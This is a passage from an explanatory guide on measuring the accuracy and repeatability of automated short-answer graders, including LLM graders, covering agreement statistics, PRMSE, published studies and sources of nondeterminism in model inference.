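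Imagine a perfect grader that always returns the true score. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. The perfect grader's correlation with one marker is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the marker's scores:

SD(*T*) / SD(*H*) = √*r*

If one marker's scores have a reliability of 0.80, a grader that makes no mistakes will have a correlation of √0.80, or 0.89, with them. The mean of two such markers' scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80), or 0.89, so the same grader's correlation with the mean is √0.89, or 0.94.

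Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* with 10,000 simulated answers whose true scores they knew. Almost perfect automated graders correlated at only 0.80 with human markers whose scores correlated with each other at 0.65. The researchers then compared a good but imperfect grader with the mean of two markers. The correlation was 0.69 when the markers agreed poorly and 0.86 when they agreed well, although the grader's scores were the same. A supplier that reports a correlation of 0.86 on one set of answers may therefore have a grader that is no better than a rival's with 0.69 on another set.

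A common remedy is to check whether the grader agrees with markers as well as the markers agree with each other. This helps, but the standard falls as the markers get worse. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.80, a grader passes once its correlation with the true scores exceeds 0.89, but if they correlate at 0.40, the grader needs only 0.63.

### Estimating agreement with error-free markers

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) estimates how well the grader predicts the true scores. Its roots include work by Haberman and Qian (2007), in *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate*, on the best way to predict a true score by combining a direct estimate with other information. Researchers at ETS developed the measure for automated scoring. Its definition is

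PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting *T*) / (variance of *T*)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the grader does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe true scores, but disagreements between two markers show how large the markers' errors are, and that amount can be subtracted.

Suppose a single marker's scores on a two-point question have a variance of 0.40. Two markers differ by one point on 16% of answers and never by two, so their mean squared difference is 0.16. Both markers contribute equally to this, so each has an error variance of 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.40 leaves a true-score variance of 0.32. The grader differs from one marker by one point on 12% of answers, for a mean squared difference of 0.12. The marker's error accounts for 0.08 of this and the grader's for 0.04. The PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.32, or 0.88.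 Without the correction for marker error, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.12/0.40, or 0.70.

In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the uncorrected figure for one grader ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the markers. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) applies PRMSE to a real question from an English test for school pupils, who described a picture for up to 2 points. c-rater, ETS's concept-matching engine, scored the answers. Two markers' scores correlated at 0.82. The engine's QWK with a marker was 0.90, but its PRMSE was 0.99, so nearly all of its apparent error came from error in the markers' scores.

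The researchers then added random noise to the engine's scores to see when pupils' results would suffer. On a shortened test, where this question carried 8.7% of the points, replacing the human score with the engine's original score typically changed a pupil's final score by about 8 points. With enough noise to cut the PRMSE to 0.46, the typical change was about 17 points, nearly a quarter of the standard deviation. Casabianca and colleagues suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, and higher where automated scores make up more of the result. Their suggestion is based on a single question, and a class test with three short answers would give each answer far more weight.

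PRMSE assumes that markers' errors are random and unrelated to the answer, but Padó and Padó found that markers disagree more on wrong and long answers. Nobody has established how much this distorts the result. PRMSE also can't detect an error that all markers share, such as a habit of rewarding length, because the "true" score contains it too. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a PRMSE of only 0.25 and a QWK of 0.86, which is a good reason to report both measures.

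### How many answers to mark

For a random sample of *n* answers with an observed agreement rate *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

At 75% agreement, the margin of error is 8.5 percentage points with 100 answers and 4.2 with 400, because halving the margin takes four times as many answers. With 100 answers, true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 84%, so the grader could be unusable or fairly good.

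The margin of error is wider for any part of the sample than for the whole. If 40 of the 400 answers earned full marks and the grader matched the reference score on 75% of those, the margin for that level would be 13 points. An institution that needs to know how well the grader scores full-mark answers, or answers from a particular group of students, has to choose a sample large enough to include enough of them.

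PRMSE needs more data because it depends on an estimate of the markers' error. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen answers with two human scores each, although 500 may be enough if the markers correlate above 0.65. With only 100 double-marked answers, their PRMSE estimates for one grader varied by 0.12 across pairs of markers who agreed well and by 1.01 across pairs who agreed poorly, which is as wide as the whole scale. A PRMSE above 1 is a sign that the sample is too small. Most teachers will never collect 1,000 double-marked answers. For them, agreement rates between the two markers and between each marker and the grader are more trustworthy.

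If the grader will be used on new questions, the number of questions in the test matters as well as the number of answers. Suppose the grader's true agreement rate varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test of 400 answers, 40 to each of ten questions, then has a margin of error of about 7.4 points instead of 4.2. Marking another 40 answers to each question reduces the margin only to 6.9, while marking 40 answers to each of ten more questions reduces it to 5.3.

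## Measuring accuracy against human scores

An institution with a test set of reliable human scores can run the grader on the same answers and compare its scores with the human ones. Suppliers often summarise the comparison in one number, usually quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). That number can look good even when the grader gets many answers wrong, because each of the common statistics ignores some kind of error.

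### Six statistics from one table

Suppose 100 students answer the carbon monoxide question, which is worth 2 points. The rows of this invented table are the reference scores and the columns are the grader's.

| Reference score | Grader gives 0 | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 31 | 33 | 36 | 100 |

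Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both:

(25 + 24 + 26) / 100 = 75%

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of the errors and the matches that would occur by chance. If 90 of 100 students had earned 0, a grader that gave everyone 0 would reach 90% agreement without reading any answers.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the grader's score *g* and the reference score *h* over *n* answers:

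MAE = Σ|*g* − *h*| / *n* = 25 / 100 = 0.25 points

Dividing a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.25 points by the 2 points available gives 0.125, which can be compared with results from questions that have different maximum marks. MAE does not show whether the grader is harsh or lenient, or how the errors are distributed. Twenty answers that are off by one point add the same amount to the MAE as ten that are off by two.

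Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance. If the grader's scores had nothing to do with the reference scores, the two would still match on 0.30 × 0.31 + 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.30 × 0.36 of the answers, or 33.3%. With *p_o* for the observed agreement and *p_e* for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*) = (0.75 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.63

Kappa counts every mismatch equally. If the grader had given 2 points instead of 1 to the five worthless answers in the top row, kappa would still be 0.63, even though giving a worthless answer full marks is a much worse mistake than giving it half marks.

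QWK takes the size of the error into account by squaring it:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance) = 1 − 0.25 / 1.27 = 0.80

The 1.27 comes from pairing the reference scores with the grader's scores at random. The five worse mistakes would lower QWK from 0.80 to 0.70. QWK penalizes one-point errors only lightly, which is a drawback on a two-point question, where one point separates a partial explanation from a complete one.

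Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the grader puts the answers in the same order as the markers. It replaces each score with its rank, gives tied answers the average of their ranks, and correlates the two sets of ranks:

ρ = covariance(rank of *g*, rank of *h*) / [SD(rank of *g*) × SD(rank of *h*)] = 0.81

Rank correlation ignores how harsh a grader is. On a four-point question where every student earns at least 1 point, a grader that took a point off every answer would have a perfect rank correlation with the human scores but never give the right score.

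The standardized mean difference (SMD) measures exactly that harshness or leniency:

SMD = (mean of *g* − mean of *h*) / pooled SD = (1.05 − 1.00) / 0.80 = 0.06

The grader is very slightly lenient overall. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the standardized mean difference (SMD), so a grader that gave all 100 students 1 point would have an SMD of 0.

The table shows which answers the grader gets wrong, but none of the six statistics does. The grader is wrong on 17% of the answers worth 0, 40% of those worth 1, and 13% of those worth 2. Ten of the 16 misgraded partial answers received full marks. In a practice exercise, those ten students would be told that their explanation was complete when half of it was missing.

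The columns show anyone who sees only the grader's scores how often each score is right. Of the 36 answers that the grader gave full marks, 10 deserved 1 point, so a teacher should expect more than a quarter of its full marks to be too high.

### The same grader in three classes

The mix of answers in a test affects QWK even more than it affects exact agreement. Suppose the grader's error rates for each kind of answer stay as they are in the table and only the mix changes.

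| Answers worth 0, 1 and 2 points | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 80 and 10 | 65% | 0.49 |
| 30, 40 and 30 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 45, 10 and 45 | 82.5% | 0.90 |

In the first class, most students half understand the topic, and this grader is weakest on their answers. The reference scores are also close together, so the disagreement expected by chance is smaller and each error lowers QWK more. A supplier that tests its grader on a class split between experts and beginners will report a much higher QWK than a teacher will see with a typical mid-course class.

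Developers can also raise QWK without improving the grader's judgement of any answer. As Casabianca and colleagues note, QWK is highest when the grader's scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the markers' scores, and developers can match these afterwards by shifting and stretching the grader's scores. This can raise QWK only as far as the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

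### The 2012 thresholds

The most widely used pass marks for automated graders come from three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). Casabianca and colleagues, also at ETS, restate them as follows:

- QWK or correlation between the grader and a marker should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between the grader and a marker should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two markers.
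- The SMD should be less than 0.15.

The rationale for 0.70 is that the grader should account for about half of the variation in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. A grader can therefore pass when the other half is unrelated to its scores. The calculation applies to correlation, and it carries over to QWK only in that QWK can't be higher than the correlation. Casabianca and colleagues give no such rationale for 0.10 or 0.15.

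Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary". Because the scores had low stakes, they used a more lenient scale to judge ETS's c-rater engine on four school science questions. The engine's agreement with human markers was moderate to good, but they concluded that it could not replace them.

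Researchers also calculate the SMD in different ways. Liu and colleagues divide by the pooled standard deviation, while Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, describe the 2012 version as dividing by the standard deviation of the human scores. The choice of standard deviation makes no practical difference for the 100 answers, but it would if the grader avoided the top and bottom of the scale.

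The grader in the table has a QWK of 0.80 and an SMD of 0.06. If two human markers had a QWK of 0.85 with each other, the drop from human agreement would be 0.05, and the grader would pass all three tests even though it misgrades 40% of the partly correct answers. With a pooled standard deviation of 0.80, a grader could give an extra point to 11 students in 100 and still pass the SMD test. The limit on the drop from human agreement is also easier to meet when the markers are worse, for the reasons given earlier about marker error.

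The thresholds were one part of Williamson and colleagues' guidelines, which were written for automated scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests, not for graders that work alone. Williamson and colleagues also wanted evidence on whether the grader measures the right thing, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether it works on other tasks, and what consequences it has for students. Wilkens and colleagues, who study French essays, complain that later research has mostly reduced this broader evaluation to QWK on a single dataset. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (2023), also about essays, finds that QWK may not be enough on its own.

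A grader that fails the thresholds on a sound test set is probably not good enough for scores that count. Even if a grader passes, its evaluation still needs to identify where it makes errors.

### Errors on partly correct answers

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in the middle, as in the invented table, in the grading of biology answers. They gave each language model a separate prompt for every criterion, with five answers that met it and five that did not. They ran each prompt three times and kept the majority verdict. The table shows the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each grader differed from the expert.

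| Question | Criteria met | Second human | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Smoking | 5 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 2.70 | 1.30 |
| Smoking | 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Smoking | All answers | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Anaemia | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| Anaemia | 5 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Anaemia | 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 2.18 |
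| Anaemia | All answers | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.42 | 3.86 |

GPT-5.2 had a deeper dip in the middle than the fine-tuned model and did no better overall than the older GPT-4o given the same ten examples.

Claude was the best of the prompted models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question, although the two share a rubric. For anaemia answers that met none of the criteria, any difference from the expert must be unearned credit, so Claude credited these answers with more than five of the ten criteria. Deciding each criterion at random would have been more accurate. The researchers do not explain this result. They wrote the prompts for GPT-4o, so the prompt may have suited Claude badly. A school that had tested Claude only on the smoking question would have had no warning of its poor performance on the anaemia question.

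The 304 test answers are spread over 11 levels on two questions, or about 14 answers per level on each question, so the figure for any single level is uncertain. The measure also counts criteria, not points, and a criterion wrongly given can cancel one wrongly withheld in the total. But the dip in the middle is hard to dismiss as noise because it appears on both questions for every GPT setup. Students in the middle are also the most likely to be near a grade boundary.

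### Physics answers with right and wrong solutions

The Durham University study *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 as markers of structured questions, essays and plots. It also tested a "committee", whose mark was the mean of the models' marks.

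The structured questions came in two sets. The first had 771 Durham exam questions, mostly worth three to six marks and often requiring derivations. The people who wrote the questions also marked the answers. The second had 1,151 questions from GCSE and A-level papers and university textbooks. These were mostly worth one or two marks and were the closest in the study to short-answer questions, though many asked for a calculation. Three markers scored each answer, and the majority decided the final score.

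GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the structured answers for an earlier project, and the researchers reused them because they had no student scripts they could use. They regard the results as an upper limit on what to expect with real students, whose mistakes may be less familiar to a language model. The researchers also had only one answer to each question, so the rank correlations show whether a model can order answers to different questions. This is easier than ordering a class's answers to the same question if some questions are worth more marks.

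On the exam questions, without a solution, the models' average error ranged from 20% of the available marks (Claude) to 25% (DeepSeek). Rank correlations with the human marks were between 0.61 and 0.69. Each model marked the second set three times, once without a solution, once with the correct one and once with a false one. The first three columns of figures give the average error as a share of the available marks, and the last three give the rank correlation.

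| Model | Error: no solution | Error: correct | Error: false | Rank: no solution | Rank: correct | Rank: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |

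Every model did better when given the correct solution. Claude's error was 0.065, close to the 0.051 difference between individual markers and the majority verdict. This comparison slightly favours the markers, because each marker's own score helped determine the majority.

To make the false solutions, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten. Compared with marking without any solution, error at least doubled for every model except DeepSeek, whose error almost doubled. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that the markers had judged fully correct. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the solution they receive and do not check the physics. That seems to describe what happened, but the prompt told the models to compare each answer strictly with the solution,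 so the experiment doesn't show that they could not have spotted the error if asked to look for one. Either way, a typing mistake in the answer key, which a human marker might have noticed, can make a whole class lose marks.

When given a false solution to grade against, four of the five models still had a QWK above the 2012 threshold of 0.70 and would have passed on that measure alone. Only DeepSeek fell below it, at 0.67. The errors were worst on answers that deserved full marks, where the models deducted between 29% and 60% of the available marks on average. An SMD would probably have exposed the problem, because so many correct answers lost marks.

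The correct solution also did not stop the models from rejecting correct answers. The researchers looked at cases where all five models gave full marks and the markers gave none, or the reverse. When the models were given a solution, the number of answers they unanimously over-credited fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five rejected rose from 9 to 12. In one case the solution was 9.4 yards and the models rejected 9.361. They also rejected sound explanations with unexpected wording. A sample answer to the carbon monoxide question might similarly help a grader catch the fluent wrong answer but make it less likely to accept the correct one about oxygen's "seat on the red cells".

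### Matching the spread of marks without ranking the work

The Durham essays show that a grader can come close to human marks on average without distinguishing better work from worse. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order matches the mean and spread but has a rank correlation of −1.

The researchers tested the models on 55 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words and a mark out of 100. Without guidance, the models' marks averaged 52.4, compared with 66.3 for the human markers. Giving the models the marking scheme hardly changed their average. The researchers then added five example scripts with their human marks, chosen from across the mark range. The models' average rose to 64.0, and the committee's mean error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. Two human markers differed by 6.8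 marks on average, so the committee now seemed more accurate than human markers.

The committee still couldn't tell good scripts from bad ones. Its rank correlation with the average human mark was 0.09 without guidance and 0.03 with the examples, and no model's correlation was clearly different from zero under any condition. The examples had taught the models roughly what marks people give. By the study's figures, a program that gave every script the average mark would be off by about 2.3 marks, a smaller error than the committee's.

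Much of the blame lies with the markers, whose marks had an average rank correlation of 0.05 with each other. The intraclass correlation for a single marker was 0.035. The average of five such markers has a reliability of only about 0.15, so even a perfect grader would correlate with it at only about 0.39. The essays are therefore weak evidence of how well language models judge physics writing, but they clearly show the danger of reporting a low average error on a test set with unreliable marks.

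The plots gave the opposite result. Three markers scored 1,400 plots from a laboratory course from 0 to 5, and agreed fairly well with each other. The three models that could read images had rank correlations with the markers' scores of between 0.84 and 0.91. Claude ranked the plots best, but Gemini's marks were closer to the markers', with a QWK of 0.93 against Claude's 0.80. An institution would therefore choose Claude to rank students, but Gemini to award a pass at a fixed mark. The models also saw the notebook that led up to each plot, which the markers did not, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

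Yeadon and colleagues attribute the differences between formats to how clearly each task defines a good answer. That explanation fits the results, but the formats also differed in who wrote the work, how many people marked it and how closely the markers agreed. Within the structured questions, errors tended to grow with the number of marks available. Both points make a short answer with explicit criteria a better candidate for automated grading than an essay.

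### Specialist answers on mechanical ventilation

A clear subject and a rubric are not always enough for a model to match human scores. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, Jade and Yartsev (2025) tested ChatGPT on 557 answers by 215 students from a postgraduate course at the University of Sydney that teaches clinicians to manage patients on ventilators. They gave the model the human expert's rubrics unchanged, with no examples, and had it grade the answers in five separate sessions. They then averaged the five scores for each answer and compared them with the expert's.

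ChatGPT scored answers an average of 1.34 marks out of 10 lower than the expert did, and the two scores differed by more than one mark on 342 answers (61%). The intraclass correlation was 0.09, which means the two scores for each answer barely agreed. ChatGPT's harsher marking does not fully explain this, because a version of the statistic that ignores a constant difference was still only 0.27. Cohen's kappa was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, but kappa counts only exact matches, and an average of five scores will seldom match a human mark exactly.

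Agreement depended on the rubric. It was highest, though still poor, on checklists that gave one mark for each treatment the student named (intraclass correlation 0.16), and lowest on a rubric that gave up to four marks for explaining how the evidence supported a treatment. The course also used categories such as "excellent" and "strong", which an experienced examiner can apply from habit but a language model has to infer the meaning of.

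This is strong evidence against giving an untested model a rubric written for experts, and weaker evidence about what a well-prepared grader could do. The reference marks came from only one person, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The paper also identifies the model inconsistently, calling it ChatGPT 4o but giving the technical name of the older GPT-4 Turbo, and reports two different standard deviations for the same differences. Both models are long out of date.

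Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, had better results with high-school mathematics and English. They tested several commercial models with three rubrics and found that more detailed rubrics gave more accurate scores. Several models predicted the human scores almost perfectly on many questions but did noticeably worse on others. Together, the two studies suggest that the rubric and the question affect accuracy at least as much as the choice of model.

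### Results from one collection of answers to another

An institution choosing a grader usually has results from other people's questions. The *S-GRADES* benchmark (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) shows that those results may be a poor guide to a grader's accuracy on the institution's own questions. It contains 14 collections of essays and short answers, uses fixed test sets and hides the correct scores for the test answers. Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with six prompt styles, which combined scored examples, general scoring principles and instructions to consider possible explanations for an answer.

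Each model's average QWK across the short-answer collections with numerical scores was between 0.34 and 0.43, far below the 0.70 threshold. Results varied widely between collections. Gemini's QWK on a set of engineering answers was −0.20, worse than expected from guessing, when the prompt included five scored examples but no scoring principles. Prompts that combined examples with principles generally produced the best results.

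To test whether scored examples transfer between collections, the researchers put five from one collection in the prompt for another. When examples from US school science answers replaced the usual ones in a prompt for English writing tasks from Chinese high schools, QWK fell by 9% for Gemini, 13% for GPT-4o mini and 17% for Llama. Transfer between essay collections was erratic. Examples from one essay collection improved Gemini's QWK on another by 9% but reduced Llama's by 96%. Essay examples always made short-answer grading worse, lowering QWK by 13% to 76%.

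The test is less direct than it sounds, because the Chinese writing tasks that the benchmark classes as short answers include letters and short compositions, and Seuti and Ray Choudhury describe the tasks as essay-like. The science answers are scored from 0 to 3 and the writing tasks from 0 to 16, so some of the loss may come from examples on the wrong scale. The experiment does show that scored examples are not interchangeable, and that a model that copes with mismatched examples in one setting may fail badly in another. The three models were already small or inexpensive when the researchers chose them, so stronger models would probably perform better, but they would not necessarily vary less.

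Older graders varied just as much in accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that, in the same study, c-rater's average QWK with human markers was 0.83 on college psychology questions and 0.62 on biology questions. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite a test in which GPT-4's QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 across questions in a single science collection.

### What an accuracy report should contain

The Texas Education Agency gives exact agreement, QWK and a standardized difference together in its evaluation of the state's scoring engine, the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*. That is a sensible minimum. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, argue that an evaluation should also take account of the purpose of the scores, the design of the test and the quality of the human scores. For a short-answer grader, a buyer should ask for the following:

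- **The grader.** The exact model version, the date of the test, the full prompt and rubric, any model solution, and the settings. Without the version, as in the ventilation study, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether it is out of date.
- **The answers.** How many there were, who wrote them, how the developers chose them, and whether the grader had already seen other answers to the same questions. The report should say plainly if a language model wrote any of them.
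- **The human scores.** How many people marked each answer, how they settled disagreements, and how well they agreed on each question.
- **A table of reference scores against grader scores for every question.** This is the most useful item, because a reader can calculate all six statistics from it and see which answers the grader gets wrong.
- **Statistics with margins of error.** Exact agreement, MAE, QWK and SMD for each question, with the formula for the SMD, and a rank correlation if the scores will rank students. PRMSE is worth adding if enough answers have two human scores.
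- **A fair human comparison.** The grader and a second marker should each face the same first marker. Comparing the grader with an average of five people, and people with each other, made the Durham committee look better than it was.
- **Results by score level and criterion.** The report should give the error rate for partly correct answers separately and state how many errors were too generous. Totals can hide a lot: Liu and colleagues cite an algebra grader that agreed with people on 91% of answers as a whole but on only 71% when it had to identify the individual errors.
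- **A trivial baseline.** The same statistics for a program that gives every answer the average or most common score. A grader that barely beats this has learned very little from the answers.
- **Missing scores.** How many answers the grader refused, failed to score or passed to a person, and whether the accuracy figures include them.
- **The pass mark and the reason for it.** The institution should choose this before seeing the results, and base it on what a wrong score would cost a student. For the carbon monoxide question, a teacher might decide that no more than one partly correct answer in ten may receive full marks. The grader in the table gave full marks to one in four.

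## Measuring whether the same answer gets the same score

An accuracy test usually compares one run of the grader with the reference scores, so it can't show whether another run would have given the same scores. To find out, an institution has to grade the same answers again and count the scores that differ. It also needs to know what causes the differences, because a remedy for chance variation won't prevent those that occur when the provider changes its model.

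### Measures of repeat agreement

Exact repeat agreement is the share of answers that get the same score on two runs. With more than two runs, it is the average over all pairs of runs. The share of scores that change is the share of answers whose score differs between at least two runs.

Suppose a grader gives each answer its usual score in 90% of runs, one point more in 5% and one point less in 5%. Two runs give the same score to 81.5% of answers (0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05²). Over three runs, 27% of answers change score at least once, and over five runs 41% do. The share that changes is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

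The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between runs with the variation between answers. If *A* is the variance between answers and *E* is the variance between runs on the same answer, then

ICC for one run = *A* / (*A* + *E*)

ICC for the mean of *k* runs = *A* / (*A* + *E*/*k*)

The ICC for the mean is always at least as high as the ICC for a single score, but it describes the scores students receive only if the institution grades every answer *k* times and averages the results. Some versions of the ICC are unaffected by a shift that applies equally to every answer. If the second run scored every answer half a point lower than the first, those versions would still indicate perfect reliability. A version that measures absolute agreement counts the shift as error, so it is the better choice for scores with a fixed pass mark.

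### An ICC of 0.977 with 36% exact agreement

Zhao and Li had three models grade the same 996 science answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection. Each model graded every answer three times, and the full results include both kinds of ICC.

| Model | ICC, mean of three runs | ICC, one run | Exact repeat agreement | Average difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.977 | 0.935 | 36% | 0.242 |
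| DeepSeek | 0.992 | 0.977 | 72% | 0.099 |
| Qianwen | 0.981 | 0.945 | 41% | 0.211 |

GPT's exact agreement looks terrible despite an ICC that looks excellent, mostly because the scoring scale is so fine. The models gave each answer five part-scores from 0 to 4, for qualities such as covering the right concepts and relating them correctly. The final score is the mean of the five, so it can take 21 values, 0.2 apart. If just one part-score changes by one point between two runs, the final scores no longer match exactly. GPT's average difference of 0.242 is little more than one 0.2 step.

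GPT's scores varied far more between answers than between runs, averaging 3.18 for correct answers and 0.86 for answers outside the subject. Standard deviations of 0.80 points between answers and 0.21 between runs, for example, would produce an ICC of about 0.94 for one run and 0.98 for the mean of three. In a class where everyone half understands the topic, the standard deviation between answers might be only 0.30. The same variation between runs would then give a one-run ICC of 0.67, even though no student's score had become less stable.

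A change of 0.2 can still matter. Zhao and Li count an answer as correct if it scores at least 3.0, so one part-score can decide the verdict. They apply this cut-off to the mean of the three runs and do not report how often the verdict changed between runs, which a student would most want to know.

Higher repeatability also did not come with higher accuracy. DeepSeek repeated its exact scores twice as often as GPT did, but it classified 84.0% of answers correctly, compared with 84.5% for GPT.

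### Random sampling and the temperature setting

A prompted language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns a number *z* for every possible next token into a probability, much as a fine-tuned grader does for score levels, but first divides each number by the temperature, *T*. The lower the temperature, the more the largest number dominates:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ exp(*z_j*/*T*)

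Suppose the model is about to write the score for the partly correct carbon monoxide answer. The token "1" has a *z* of 1.5, the token "2" has 1.1, and no other token is likely. At a temperature of 1, the model writes 1 in 60% of runs and 2 in 40%. At 0.5, it writes 1 in 69% of runs, and at 0.1, in 98%. At a temperature of 0, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the largest *z*, which here is "1".

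An institution can isolate the effect of sampling by grading the same answers several times in quick succession at the temperature it plans to use, then repeating this at 0 with everything else fixed. Any extra score changes at the higher temperature come from sampling, and they can be substantial. AlGhamdi cites a 2026 study by Xue, Xiao and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each answer five times. The agreement among its scores, corrected for chance, was 0.985 at a temperature of 0 and 0.750 at 1.

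Some services also let the user fix a seed, the starting value for the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the draws repeatable but does not prevent differences in the numbers used to make them.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

In *Language Model Council* (2024), only 13 of the 20 models gave identical ratings on every repetition, even at a temperature of 0. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) found in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that, at the same temperature, a fine-tuned Llama model scored test answers with complete consistency but GPT-4 did not.

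The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Rounding would not make results vary if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the way servers process requests from many users together. The software picks an order of addition that suits the number of requests, which depends on how busy the server is. A student's answer can therefore produce slightly different numbers at noon and at midnight, even though the server would produce identical numbers if it received the same set of requests again.

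A tiny numerical difference changes the output only where two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token can alter everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The responses included 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

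Hardware and batch size can also change a model's results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at a temperature of 0 on mathematics and programming problems, under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of a model that writes long reasoning before its answer had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. For the two models that don't reason at length, it was about 2 points. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 during the calculation removed nearly all the variation.

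These were not grading tasks, and two differently worded explanations can end in the same score. But rounding has more chances to affect the score when a grader reasons at length first. It is much less likely to change the score from a fine-tuned model that picks the most probable score level, because two levels would have to be almost exactly tied.

Software can keep the order of addition the same whatever the load. With that change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), normal processing gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the repeatable mode gave the same output every time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the SGLang version reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how to apply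 this method only to requests that need it, so a provider could in principle offer repeatable grading without slowing down other users.

Thinking Machines Lab's fix does not guarantee identical results on different types of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve this problem. A school that uses a hosted model can't install such fixes itself. As recently as November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* described the assumption that temperature 0 gives repeatable results as widespread and wrong.

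An institution that runs a model on its own computers can test for this effect by grading the same answers one at a time and then 32 at a time, at a temperature of 0. A customer of a hosted model can't see the server's load, but can repeat the same requests at busy and quiet times on the same day. To compare providers, the customer can send identical requests to two companies that host the same open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download).

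### Silent model updates

A provider can change a model's weights, safety rules or processing software without changing the endpoint, the address where customers send requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where the customer usually decides when to install a new version.

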